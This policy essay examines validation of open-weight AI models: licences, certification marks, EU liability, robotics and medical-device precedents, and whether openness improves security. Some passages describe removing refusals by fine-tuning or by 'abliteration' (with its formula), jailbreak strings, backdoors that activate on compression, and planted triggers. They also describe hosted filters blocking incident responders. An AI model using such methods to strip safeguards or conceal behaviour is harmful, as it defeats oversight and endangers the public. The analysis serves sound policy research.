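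If a statute required the developers of Apertus to have each new model tested before posting it, they could still use Apache 2.0. If they skipped the test, they would break the statute, but people who downloaded the model would still have a valid copyright licence. Those people might not be allowed to share their copies, however. The statute would have to specify whether the duty covers only the first publication or every later one. It is settled law that a licence is separate from a statutory duty, although no court has applied this to a validation duty.

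### A condition in the licence

A publisher might instead write the requirement into the licence, for example by allowing distribution of modified versions only after an accredited body has validated them. If copyright covers weights, a court could enforce this condition more easily than a ban on certain uses, because copyright directly controls copying and distribution. The GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* argues that conditions on use extend copyright beyond those acts.

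The licence would no longer be open source, however. Criterion 3 in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) requires a licence to let people modify the work and distribute the result under the same terms. With a validation clause, they could do so only if an outside body agreed. Criterion 7 requires that everyone who receives the work get the same rights without needing a further licence, and a validator's approval would closely resemble a further licence. An existing legal duty to validate would not change this, because the organisation would presumably treat that law like export controls, which a licence may mention but not incorporate.

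The free-software movement's definition is stricter. According to the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, people must be able to share their versions without asking or paying for permission, and without having to notify anyone. Even a clause merely requiring them to tell CAISI about a new version would fail. But the definition accepts a clause requiring anyone who has distributed a modified version to send a copy to an earlier developer who asks for it. A publisher could use such a clause to collect popular modified versions and test them. The testing would happen after release, but it is probably as close to validation as a free licence can get.

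GPL version 3's ban on further restrictions conflicts with a validation clause. Section 7 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) lists the extra terms that people may add, such as requirements to credit authors or mark changed versions, and validation is not among them. The licence lets recipients delete any other restriction, but a court might not let them delete one that the copyright holder added. In *Neo4j v. PureThink* (2022), a publisher had licensed its software under a close relative of the GPL and added a ban on selling the software. Another company removed the ban, and a US appeals court sided with the publisher in a decision that is not binding precedent.

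Under section 12 of the GPL, anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and another obligation, such as a court order or contract, may not distribute the work at all. A duty only to test does not create this conflict, because a person can have the model tested and then pass it on with all the GPL's freedoms. A conflict would arise if an authority approved a model on condition that every downloader promised not to fine-tune it on virology. Somebody who received the model under the GPL could not demand that promise from others, so they could not share the model. Under Apache 2.0, they could add the promise to the terms of their own modified version. The original publisher could avoid the conflict by choosing another licence, since it does not need the GPL's permission to distribute its own work.

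Publishers can also check downloaders without changing the licence. When Apple put an export clause into one of its licences, Linux Today's *The APSL and Export Controls* recommended removing the clause and checking downloaders' eligibility on the download page instead. Apple would then obey the law itself without imposing export conditions on others through its licence. The download gate for Apertus could include such a check, though it would miss people who got the model from someone else.

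### A certification mark

A certification mark rewards validation without restricting anyone's right to share a model. It is a trademark that an organisation lets others put on goods that meet its standard, like the UL mark on electrical equipment. Publishing an unvalidated model would remain lawful, but putting the mark on it would infringe the trademark.

This fits open licences well. The Open Source Definition lets a licence require modified versions to carry a different name or version number. Apache 2.0 gives no right to use the publisher's trademarks, except to describe where the work came from. O'Reilly's *The Apache License, v1.1 and v2.0* explains that an earlier, stricter version let anyone copy the code, but nobody could put "Apache" in the name of a derived product without written permission. The Open Source Initiative has its own mark for licences that meet its definition. The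 Drop Times' *Open Source Initiative* describes the mark as creating "a nexus of trust".

US trademark law also limits abuse by the mark's owner, which can lose the mark if it sells the certified goods itself or unfairly refuses to certify goods that meet the standard. Meta therefore could not own a safety mark and put it on Llama, and a body set up by closed developers could not refuse to certify an open-weight model that passed its tests.

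The validation mark should refer to one exact file, and publishers should be careful where they announce it. SPDX's text of the *Apache License 2.0* (2004) requires people who distribute a modified work to keep the attribution notices from the original's NOTICE file, except those that don't apply to any part of the modified work. If a publisher recorded its validation in that file, a hobbyist who had removed the model's refusals might in good faith copy the statement into the modified version.

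A safety mark works only if buyers ask for it. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open software, data and other works that serve development goals, but *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had not yet recognised any AI systems. The alliance is still adapting its standard to AI. Governments could create demand for a safety mark by buying only validated models, but the lack of a mark would not deter criminals from using a model.

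### One model, changed four times

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion word fragments, which takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A validator tests the model, and the company publishes it under Apache 2.0. Other people then compress it, fine-tune it, merge it with another model and host the result, all of which the licence permits.

The model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the 10^26 operations in California's law and the July version of FRONTIER. The EU's rules are therefore the best existing guide to who would be responsible for a new check. Under those rules, people who modify a model become providers when the modification uses a third of the original computing, which for this model is 4 × 10^24 operations.

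Compressing the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the file from 200 gigabytes to 50. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that an original provider's later work on a model never creates a new one, so if the company compresses the model itself, the result is still the same model. The company must keep assessing the model's risks throughout its life. If someone else compresses the model, they use far too little computing to become a provider.

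Compression usually makes a model slightly less capable, so evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability should still hold after compression, but evidence that it behaves well may not. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that someone can train a model to behave normally at full precision and misbehave once compressed. A validator should therefore test the common compressed versions too, which takes little extra work if done at the same time.

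**Fine-tuning.** A hobbyist now fine-tunes the compressed model for ten hours on one rented processor. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, this takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, nearly 300,000 times less than the threshold. If the company had not disclosed how much computing it used and the hobbyist could not estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10^25 operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, and the fine-tuning would still fall far below it.

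But the compute figure is only a rule of thumb. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Ten hours spent removing a capable model's refusals could meet that test. The European Commission has told developers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so it probably would not pursue the hobbyist, but the guidelines leave it some room to do so. If it did, the hobbyist would have to document only the changes and the new training data.

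**Merging.** Another hobbyist merges the fine-tuned model with a second model of the same design. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each pair of weights:

merged weight = α × (weight in A) + (1 − α) × (weight in B)

α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each model contributes. Merging takes about three operations per weight, or 3 × 10^11 in total, which is about one thirteen-trillionth of the threshold. Yet the merged model may combine one parent's knowledge of biology with the other's low refusal rate, so validating both parents would not show that the merged model was safe.

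The guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), mention merging but treat the result as the same model only if the original provider does the merging. When someone else does it, it is unclear which computing counts towards the modification. Almost any merger of two large models would create a new provider if the second model's training counts, but no merger would if only the averaging counts. Copyright is just as uncertain. If the second model is under the GPL and copyright covers weights, the merged model would probably have to be under the GPL too.

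**Hosting.** Finally, a company sells access to the merged model without changing its weights, though it may make the model more capable by connecting it to a web browser or better agent software. If neither hobbyist became a provider, it is hard to find anyone required to do a new assessment of the merged model under the EU's rules for models. The company could still have duties as the provider of a product built on the model.

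The table compares the EU's compute test with two other kinds of rule a legislature could choose. The last two columns are inferences, because the answers would depend on how the legislature worded the rule.

| Change | New validation under the EU's compute test? | Under a capability rule? | Under a substantial-modification rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | No | No, unless the ability rises | No, unless the behaviour changes |
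| Fine-tuning by a hobbyist | Almost certainly not | Yes, if the new version passes the threshold | Yes, if it removes refusals or adds dangerous knowledge |
| Merging | Unclear | Yes, if the merged model passes the threshold | Probably |
| Hosting | No | Only if the host's tools count | Only if the host's tools count |

If testing were required only above a capability threshold, few hobbyists could afford the tests that would show whether a new version of a model had passed it. Anthropic favours such a threshold, with an exemption for smaller developers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The exemption would spare hobbyists the expense of testing, but the new version would go untested however dangerous it was.

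A better rule would let the original validation cover modified versions up to a limit. If the validator had retrained the company's model with a million dollars of computing, as OpenAI assumed an attacker might do with gpt-oss, and found no serious danger, a ten-hour fine-tune should not need a new test. A modifier would need a new test only after going beyond what the validator had tried, for example by using more computing or merging in a model with knowledge the original lacked. If a hobbyist made the modified version, the duty could fall on the first company to host it commercially, which has the money for testing and knows what tools it has added.

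### When a later review fails

Suppose a review a year later finds that the original model can help novices grow a dangerous virus. The company can delete its download page, but it cannot revoke the Apache licence. Under the GNU Project's definition, software is not free if its developer can revoke the rights of users who have done nothing wrong, so a licence that ended after a failed review would not be a free software licence.

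If the order is constitutional, a government can still forbid further distribution, and the licence would be no defence. It could also forbid people to keep copies, but the police would rarely find those copies. In practice, an order could make repositories remove the model and cloud companies stop running it. It would therefore protect people mainly from users who had not yet downloaded the model or who needed rented hardware.

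Finding the modified versions would be harder. A repository can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, but compression, fine-tuning and merging change the hash. The repository would therefore need records of which models came from which. Chae and colleagues propose cryptographic signatures on model cards, and labels that software can read and pass on automatically from a model to its modified versions. Honest users would keep these records, but someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could leave them out.

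The certifier can withdraw its mark from the original immediately. If the review found a dangerous ability, modified versions that inherited the validation should lose it too, because they probably have the same ability.

### What repositories could have to do

Repositories do not take on a provider's duties under the EU guidelines (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*), but they have duties under other laws. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. Hosts can become liable if they know about such content and do not act quickly, but governments may not make them monitor everything they store. The Act defines illegal content broadly, so it would probably include a model published in breach of a validation law, though no court has decided this.

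In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over information their users post. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as such information. The protection does not cover federal crimes, and Congress could write an exception for unvalidated models.

Repositories have not kept out harmful models on their own. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's July finding that seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3%, apparently of a larger group, had any moderation. This harm is easy to detect without a laboratory, which suggests that voluntary checks would also miss less visible dangers.

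A site with hundreds of thousands of models could not realistically test every upload, but a duty to check records would be much easier to meet. For uploads above a certain size, the repository could ask for a validation certificate and compare the file's hash with the one on the certificate. If the uploader claimed that the model was a minor modification, the repository could publish that claim and remove the model if the claim proved false. Dangerous models below the size threshold would still get through.

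Companies that run models for customers could take on more duties than repositories, because they can see how much a customer uses a model, investigate complaints and cut off access. A repository can do none of these once someone has downloaded a file. Strict duties on well-known repositories would push some publishers towards foreign sites or file-sharing networks, where nobody checks the models. The duties would still reduce casual access, because most people use the sites that are easiest to find.

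### Liability and "as is"

The law limits how much liability an open licence can disclaim. English law, for example, does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Section 17 of the GPL provides that, if the licence's disclaimers are invalid, courts should apply whatever local law comes closest to a complete waiver.

The disclaimers do not bind strangers whom the model harms, but those people could struggle to win in court. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, says there is no precedent on whether it is negligent to release an open-weight model that later enables a large attack. The victim would have to show that the publisher should have foreseen the attack and that the release helped cause it, even though a criminal chose to carry it out.

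A validation duty would make some of these cases easier to decide. In most US states, breaking a safety law either counts as negligence or is evidence of it, so a publisher that skipped a required test would find a negligence claim harder to defend. Passing the test would be good evidence of reasonable care but not usually a complete defence. The publisher should also describe the result precisely, because a customer who paid for a model advertised as "validated safe" could argue that the phrase was a promise that the "as is" clause could not cancel.

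The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make European law stricter for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers of software, including AI systems, will be liable when defects cause injury or some types of property damage, even if they were not negligent. They cannot exclude this liability by contract, so an "as is" clause is no defence. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

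The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The two hobbyists in the example would therefore probably escape liability, but the company that sells access to their merged model probably would not. It could try to recover its losses from the original publisher, but the Apache disclaimer would make that difficult. It is less clear whether a file of weights alone counts as software, or whether a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers can use the exemption. Until courts decide, commercial hosts have the most to lose from an untested model, and they may start asking for validation before any law requires it.

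## Open robotics software and the approval of machines

Many machines that run open software already need a safety assessment before sale. Authorities regulate the finished machine and hold its supplier responsible, but they do not usually check the software when its developers publish it. This makes sense for robots because a program can injure someone only once it controls a motor, and the danger then depends largely on the motor. The same planning code might move a toy or a factory arm that weighs as much as a car.

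### What robotics developers publish

ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, is a collection of free software that passes messages between a robot's sensors, planning programs and motors. Its core is mostly under Apache 2.0, while add-on packages have their own, often permissive, licences. The latest version, Lyrical Luth, came out on 22 May 2026 and will be supported until May 2031. According to Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*, 110 volunteers worked through about 2,650 test cases before the release to find bugs, but they did not check whether any particular robot was safe. In August, Open Robotics (2026) announced a single update with 129 new packages and 372 revised ones. No authority could review software at that pace, and any one robot uses only a small part of the software.

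Developers also publish models that control robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the box", and produces the robot's movements. OpenVLA, from Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions, learned from about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. LeRobot is Hugging Face's toolkit for recording demonstrations, training such models and running them. *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) added support for several more models, including Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 for humanoid robots.

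| Project | What it contains | Licence | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS 2 Lyrical Luth | Software for connecting a robot's parts | Mostly Apache 2.0 | May 2026 |
| LeRobot 0.6.0 | Tools for training and running robot models | Apache 2.0 | July 2026 |
| OpenVLA | A model with 7 billion weights | MIT for the code; Meta's Llama 2 terms also cover the weights | June 2024 |
| openpi, from Physical Intelligence | Code and weights for the π0 and π0.5 models | Apache 2.0, but the models build on Google's PaliGemma, which has its own terms | π0.5 in September 2025 |

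None of these licences requires a safety test, but OpenVLA's weights are subject to Meta's use policy for Llama 2, which forbids operating "heavy machinery". A company could therefore breach the model's terms by using it to operate a large robot, even if the robot meets every safety law.

### What an integrator has to do

A company might buy a robot arm, add a gripper and cameras, install ROS 2 and an openpi model, and sell the result to a warehouse as a packing cell. The industry calls such a company an integrator. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the arm's maker and another for the integrator. The 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work beside people and added cybersecurity requirements.

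The integrator first defines the cell's task, the space the robot moves in, and how people might foreseeably misuse the cell. It then identifies the hazards, including those during cleaning and repair. It removes what it can by design, adds guards or automatic stops for the rest, and warns users about any remaining danger. It must also decide how reliable each automatic stop has to be, and test the finished cell.

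If the arm may touch people, the integrator measures how hard it presses. The earlier guidance limited the force on a trapped hand to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. An engineer can check this with a force gauge without knowing anything about the software.

ISO 10218 is voluntary, but the EU's safety requirements for machines are mandatory. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Before selling the cell, its manufacturer must compile a technical file, complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. It must keep the documents for at least ten years. Authorities can demand the source code in the file if they need it to check the cell's safety. If the cell turns out not to comply, the manufacturer must fix, withdraw or recall it.

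The arm alone usually counts as "partly completed machinery" because it has no specific application yet. The integrator gives it a specific application and so becomes the manufacturer of the cell. A warehouse that built the same cell for its own use would also have the manufacturer's duties. However, the Regulation excludes research machines made for temporary use in laboratories.

The ROS 2 developers normally have no duties under the Regulation, since a general-purpose library is not a machine. But software supplied separately to perform a safety function can count as a safety component, and commercial supply includes supply free of charge. If a sensor company gave away a program that stops a robot when a person approaches, the company might have to assess that program like any other product.

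### When a safety function learns

Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, as Baker McKenzie (2025) explains. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. Two of the six cover safety components and built-in systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure safety functions.

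The openpi model in the packing cell decides how to move the arm. If a separate, conventional controller cuts the power whenever someone breaks a beam of light around the cell, the model does not perform that safety function. The integrator can then do its own assessment of the cell, however unpredictable the model is. If the integrator instead relied on a neural network to recognise people and stop the arm, it might need an outside assessor. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep learned models out of safety functions.

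Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so the term might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also those that finish learning beforehand. Most models are of the second kind. The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrower reading, but a neural network can be just as hard to inspect after its training has stopped. A manufacturer that uses one to detect people would be unwise to assume that it needs no outside assessment.

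A warehouse could also keep changing its model, because LeRobot 0.6.0 includes a tool that turns a robot's failures into new training data. Under the Regulation, a change made after sale is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a danger, and it requires certain new protective measures. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the light beam still protects people from the retrained arm, the retraining probably isn't a substantial modification. This test is better than the AI Act's one-third computing threshold for modified models, because it depends on the danger rather than the amount of training.

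The EU changed the rules for AI in machines in July 2026. Inside Privacy reports that the AI Act's full list of duties for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery, and that the Commission must add AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The Act's duties still apply directly to medical devices, according to techUK.

Some of the technical standards are also late. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked for the cybersecurity requirements to be delayed to match the Cyber Resilience Act's date, because they did not expect the relevant standards until late 2026.

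### Tidepool Loop

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much can kill them. Loop is an iPhone app that reads a glucose sensor, predicts the wearer's blood sugar and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes. Its original developers, Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb, published the code for free. Patients built the app themselves and connected it to pumps whose makers had never intended them to be used this way. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, warned against unauthorised insulin systems after one patient received an overdose.

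In 2018 the non-profit Tidepool set out to get an approved version of Loop. It hired some of the people who had worked on the software, MedTech Dive reports. Its chief executive, Howard Look, told T1D Exchange that Tidepool brought the community's code into its existing quality management system. Such a system requires a company to write down what the software must do, test each requirement, record every change and investigate complaints.

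Patients were already using Loop, so Tidepool also had evidence that a secret product would have lacked before launch. The Jaeb Center for Health Research followed 558 of them for six months. Their average time in the target glucose range rose from 67% to 73%. The study had no control group, and people who build their own medical software are probably more careful than most patients.

Tidepool applied for FDA clearance at the end of 2020, and the agency cleared its app in January 2023 for people aged six and over. The app is available only on prescription, according to The Hospitalist. Braune, Hussain and Lal (2023) describe this as the first regulatory clearance of an open-source insulin-dosing algorithm. They object that the algorithms in commercial systems are secret, even though they make life-and-death decisions.

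After the FDA cleared the app, Tidepool still needed a pump maker before the app could go on sale, because the agency had reviewed the controller separately from the pump and sensor. DiabetesWise reports that Medtronic and Tidepool decided to stop developing a compatible Medtronic pump, while Insulet put its resources into its own system. Tidepool now licenses the app to Sequel Med Tech, which sells it as twiist Loop.

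The community version stayed available throughout, and Tidepool's help pages still explain how people who use that version can upload their data. The volunteers who maintain it can change the code without asking the FDA because the clearance covers only Tidepool's version. Patients can choose between a tested product with a company behind it and newer software that they build at their own risk. This arrangement is easier to accept for Loop than for a hacking model because Loop's risks fall mostly on the people who benefit from it.

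### openpilot

openpilot steers, accelerates and brakes a car while the driver watches the road. Its developer, comma.ai, first planned to sell a finished device. SemiWiki describes a phone-sized unit that replaced the rear-view mirror, initially in certain Honda and Acura models. In October 2016 the US road safety regulator sent the company's founder, George Hotz, a list of questions and threatened fines of $21,000 a day if he did not answer. Hotz cancelled the product.

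Just over a month later, comma.ai published the software under the MIT licence. The company now sells a small computer with cameras. Owners install openpilot on this device and connect it to their cars. The project's documentation calls openpilot "alpha quality software for research purposes only", says it is not a product, and makes users responsible for obeying local law.

Hotz had no approval to apply for, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator investigates afterwards. Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops to disable required safety equipment, but the ban does not cover owners working on their own cars. Leaving the installation to owners therefore removes a legal obstacle without making the software any safer. The regulator could still act against comma.ai over a defect in the device the company sells.

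comma.ai does take precautions. Separate code limits how sharply openpilot can steer or brake, so that the driver has time to take over, and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Anyone can edit these parts. The company says it will ban devices from its servers if they run versions that weaken the protections, but the modified software would still drive the car.

Outsiders can test openpilot after release. In 2020 the magazine *Consumer Reports* ranked it first among 17 driver-assistance systems, ahead of those from General Motors and Tesla. But the magazine tested one version in one car. openpilot supports hundreds of car models, and other people publish modified versions. The result therefore covers very few of the combinations of software and car on the road.

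A carmaker that uses open software has duties that do not apply to an owner who installs openpilot. UN Regulation 156, which applies to new cars in the EU, requires a system for managing software updates. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to keep a list of their open-source components, validate updates, and make sure that cars can verify an update and return to the previous version.

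### Locking a device to its approved version

A manufacturer that has had one version of its software assessed may want to stop customers from installing another. It can build the device to run only software carrying the manufacturer's digital signature. When this is done with free software, the GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* calls it "tivoization", after the TiVo video recorder, and explains that GPL version 3 forbids it.

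Section 6 of the licence requires a company that sells a "User Product" containing GPL software to supply the information, including any keys, that buyers need to install and run modified versions. User Products are goods that people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, plus anything designed for installation in a home. A robot lawnmower would qualify, but a packing cell with only industrial uses would not.

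The rule does not require the company to give a warranty or updates for modified software, and the company can block a modified device from a network that the changes would harm. It also does not have to provide installation information if nobody, including the company, can change the software. Relying on that exception is a poor choice for a safety-critical device, because the company could not fix a dangerous bug.

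The company may not have to hand over its own signing key. *Safely Copylefted Cars* (Kuhn and Webster, 2017) argues that it could provide another way to install modified software. *Automotive Software Governance and Copyleft* (Shuttleworth and Moglen, 2018) describes one such way, in which a car owner who wants to change the media player asks the carmaker for a signed permission that works only in that car. The modified player runs, but the carmaker can cut its access to other systems, and a garage can restore the original version. Moglen was the Free Software Foundation's lawyer when it drafted GPL version 3, and Shuttleworth runs the company that makes the software they recommend.

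This works well for a media player but less well for brakes. GPL version 3 requires that the modified program's continued functioning not be "prevented or interfered with solely because modification has been made", and a braking program that lost access to the brakes would be useless. The carmaker could keep GPL version 3 code out of the braking system, or get the copyright holders to waive the rule, which the licence allows.

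Most robot makers can avoid the problem. ROS 2's core licence has no installation rule, and Linux, which usually runs underneath it, is under GPL version 2. In December 2025 a judge in a case against the television maker Vizio ruled that version 2 does not require a company to help customers reinstall modified software so that the device keeps working properly. DLA Piper (2026) stresses that the ruling does not apply to version 3. Corbet (2026) suggests in *GPLv2 and installation requirements* that much of the industry built around Linux might have left if Linux had adopted version 3.

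A publisher of open weights does not control the hardware its model runs on, so it cannot lock that hardware to an approved version. A hospital could buy a robot that runs only the approved version, but anyone could still download the model and run an altered version on a rented server.

### What carries over to general models

Approving a machine depends heavily on defining its use. The FDA could judge Tidepool Loop by whether it kept blood sugar in a safe range, because it only doses insulin. Kimi K3 can write software, answer medical questions and attack a network, and Moonshot cannot know which of these a downloader wants it to do. A company that builds K3 into a medical device knows what the device is for, so regulators can assess the device much as they would any other, without restricting the weights.

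Holding the integrator responsible also works for companies that sell products based on open models, because they choose the tools, know the customers and can be found. It does not help with people who download a model to misuse it, since they don't need to sell anything. With openpilot, responsibility is unclear even among people who mean well, because one party writes the code, another modifies it and the owner installs it.

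Some of a model's dangerous abilities can be tested, as the hacking evaluations of K3 showed, but there is no agreed limit for them like the 140 newtons for a trapped hand. Machine rules also cover only foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching past a guard to save time, and not deliberate attempts to hurt people. Evaluators of open weights have to consider people who want to cause harm, who can also alter the model and pass it on to thousands of others.

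The packing cell's light beam protects people whatever the model does, because the model cannot switch it off. Nobody can attach such a barrier to downloaded weights, because the user controls the whole computer. The nearest equivalents are measures that protect possible victims, such as maintaining networks well and having DNA manufacturers check orders for dangerous sequences. These would work against both Chinese and American models, but they would have to be in place before a capable model came out.

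## Whether openness makes models more secure

Many opponents of validation believe that publishing weights makes people safer. If they are right, a rule that delayed publication would do harm even if the tests worked perfectly. They argue that determined attackers will get capable models anyway, by stealing them, tricking hosted ones or downloading foreign ones, so secrecy mostly handicaps everyone else. They also argue that once the weights are public, thousands of independent researchers can look for faults and build better safeguards, and a small hospital can defend itself with the same tools its attackers use. The argument comes from cryptography and software, where openness has a good but imperfect record.

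### Ciphers and source code

The 19th-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People can change a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a leaked design may take years. A designer whose cipher meets this standard loses little by publishing the design and gets free criticism. NIST chose AES, the main cipher in use today, through a public contest in which cryptographers spent about two years trying to break 15 candidates.

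Programmers have a similar saying, from the writer Eric Raymond, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". It is less reliable than Kerckhoffs's principle, because publishing code lets people read it but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which is free software that encrypts connections to websites. In December 2011 one of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed a new feature, missed a mistake in it and added it to the code. The feature let a computer send a server a short message, state its length and get the message back, but the server never checked the stated length. An attacker could send one word, claim it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever else was in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys.

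Anyone could have read the faulty code in OpenSSL, but nobody reported the bug, known as Heartbleed, until April 2014, when Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time. By then it affected around half a million secure web servers. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, a new industry fund paid for two full-time developers, which improved review more than two years of public access had. A fix came out the day the bug was announced, but over 300,000 servers still lacked it two months later.

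The 2024 backdoor in xz, a free compression tool, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping with the project, while apparently fake accounts pressed its maintainer to share control. Jia Tan then added hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key take over many Linux machines. The developer who found it explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that he investigated because logins on a test system were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

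Openness then helped a great deal. Freund could trace the delay through the code and publish his findings, and Linux distributors went back to a safe version before the backdoor had spread far. But code review had missed the backdoor. The attacker had hidden most of it in compressed test files that people can't read, and the line that activated it was only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where developers read the code.

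### What carries over to weights

Anyone can download an open model's weights, but they can't be read line by line like source code. In this respect they resemble the test files that hid the xz backdoor. Researchers can run the model, measure its internal activity and change parts of it to see what happens. These methods find many faults but can easily miss one that appears only in response to a rare prompt.

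The organisers of a 2023 contest planted secret triggers in language models, then gave teams the models' weights and the outputs that the triggers produced. The best methods scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the triggers, roughly what a team could get by picking random sentences of a similar kind. In 2022, cryptographers proved that, for some simple kinds of network, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will detect, even if the tester has the weights and the training data. The proof doesn't cover large language models, but it means that nobody can promise inspection will find every backdoor in every kind of model.

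Being able to inspect a model still helps reviewers find problems. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. The successful teams relied heavily on searching the training data, which most open-weight publishers don't release.

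Fixing a fault is harder still. The lessons of open-source software apply well to faults that endanger the user. A website owner installs the OpenSSL fix because the flaw exposes the owner, and a company that runs an open-weight model as an agent has the same reason to install a version that resists hijacking. The lessons apply badly to faults that endanger other people. If a model helps people carry out attacks, the copies that most need updating belong to the attackers, who will keep the old version.

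Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if everything except the key is public, doesn't favour publishing model weights either. A closed model's safeguards depend on keeping the weights secret, so the weights serve as the key, and publishing them leaves no secret to protect the safeguards. Refusals trained into an open-weight model fail Kerckhoffs's test because anyone with the file can remove them. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model works better, because an attacker who knows exactly how the developer did it still has to supply the missing knowledge.

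### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The most prominent argument that openness makes models more secure appeared on 24 July 2026, in an open letter shared by Nvidia's chief executive. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that had signed by 2 August and credits Microsoft with organising the letter. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's behalf on 27 July. He agreed with much of the letter and opposed a ban on open weights, but disputed the letter's claims about security.

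| | Letter shared by Nvidia | Reply from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A broad community can find weaknesses and develop protections | Open weights may just as well make safeguards harder to develop |
| Defenders' access | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Broad access may help attackers more |
| Single points of failure | A few closed models concentrate the risk | No direct answer |
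| Biological attack | Not discussed | Attack may be quick, while defence takes years |

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that people need to run downloaded models, Microsoft rents out computing power, Meta publishes weights and Hugging Face hosts them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which free ones undercut. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied that a ban would shield US companies from competition but that this had never been the goal. He wants all sufficiently capable models to be tested, and Anthropic would pass such tests more easily than an open-weight rival, which can't rely on filters. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models but also publish some weights,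 signed the letter after first staying out.

### Research on safeguards

Developers have learned a good deal about safeguards from research on open weights. In 2023 researchers found strings of characters that made Vicuna, an open chatbot, answer harmful requests. They needed its weights to calculate how each small change to the prompt would affect the answer. Many of the strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT, whose developers could then defend against them.

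A year later another team studied refusals in 13 open chat models. While a model processes a prompt, its internal state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers found a single direction r, a list of the same length scaled to have length 1, that largely controls whether the model refuses. They replaced h with

h − (h · r) r

which removes the part of the state that lies along r, and the models mostly stopped refusing. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. The finding improved the understanding of refusals, but it also gave everyone a cheap way to remove them without any fine-tuning. The Centre for Future Generations reports that thousands of these "abliterated" models are available on Hugging Face.

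The signatories are therefore right that open weights help people study safeguards, but as Amodei says, the models don't necessarily end up safer. Closed developers may benefit most, because they can apply what others discover to models already in use. Researchers also seldom need the most capable model available. Vicuna was well behind ChatGPT, but they still used it to find ChatGPT's weaknesses. Such research is a good reason to keep publishing ordinary open models, but a weaker reason to publish the first model with some dangerous ability, which selected researchers could study in private.

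### Attackers and defenders

An earlier incident at Hugging Face illustrates the letter's second claim. AI agents broke into the company's systems in July 2026, and its staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the hosts' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the credentials it mentioned in-house. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let the company do the work "without asking anyone's permission."

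Delangue runs a business built on open models, but the problem was real. It shows that defenders need models that won't refuse their requests, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the same models. Developers of closed models could verify defenders in advance and switch off the filters for them. Defenders would still depend on the developer's approval and might have to send the developer sensitive data. Running a model on their own machines therefore has advantages that verified access can't fully match.

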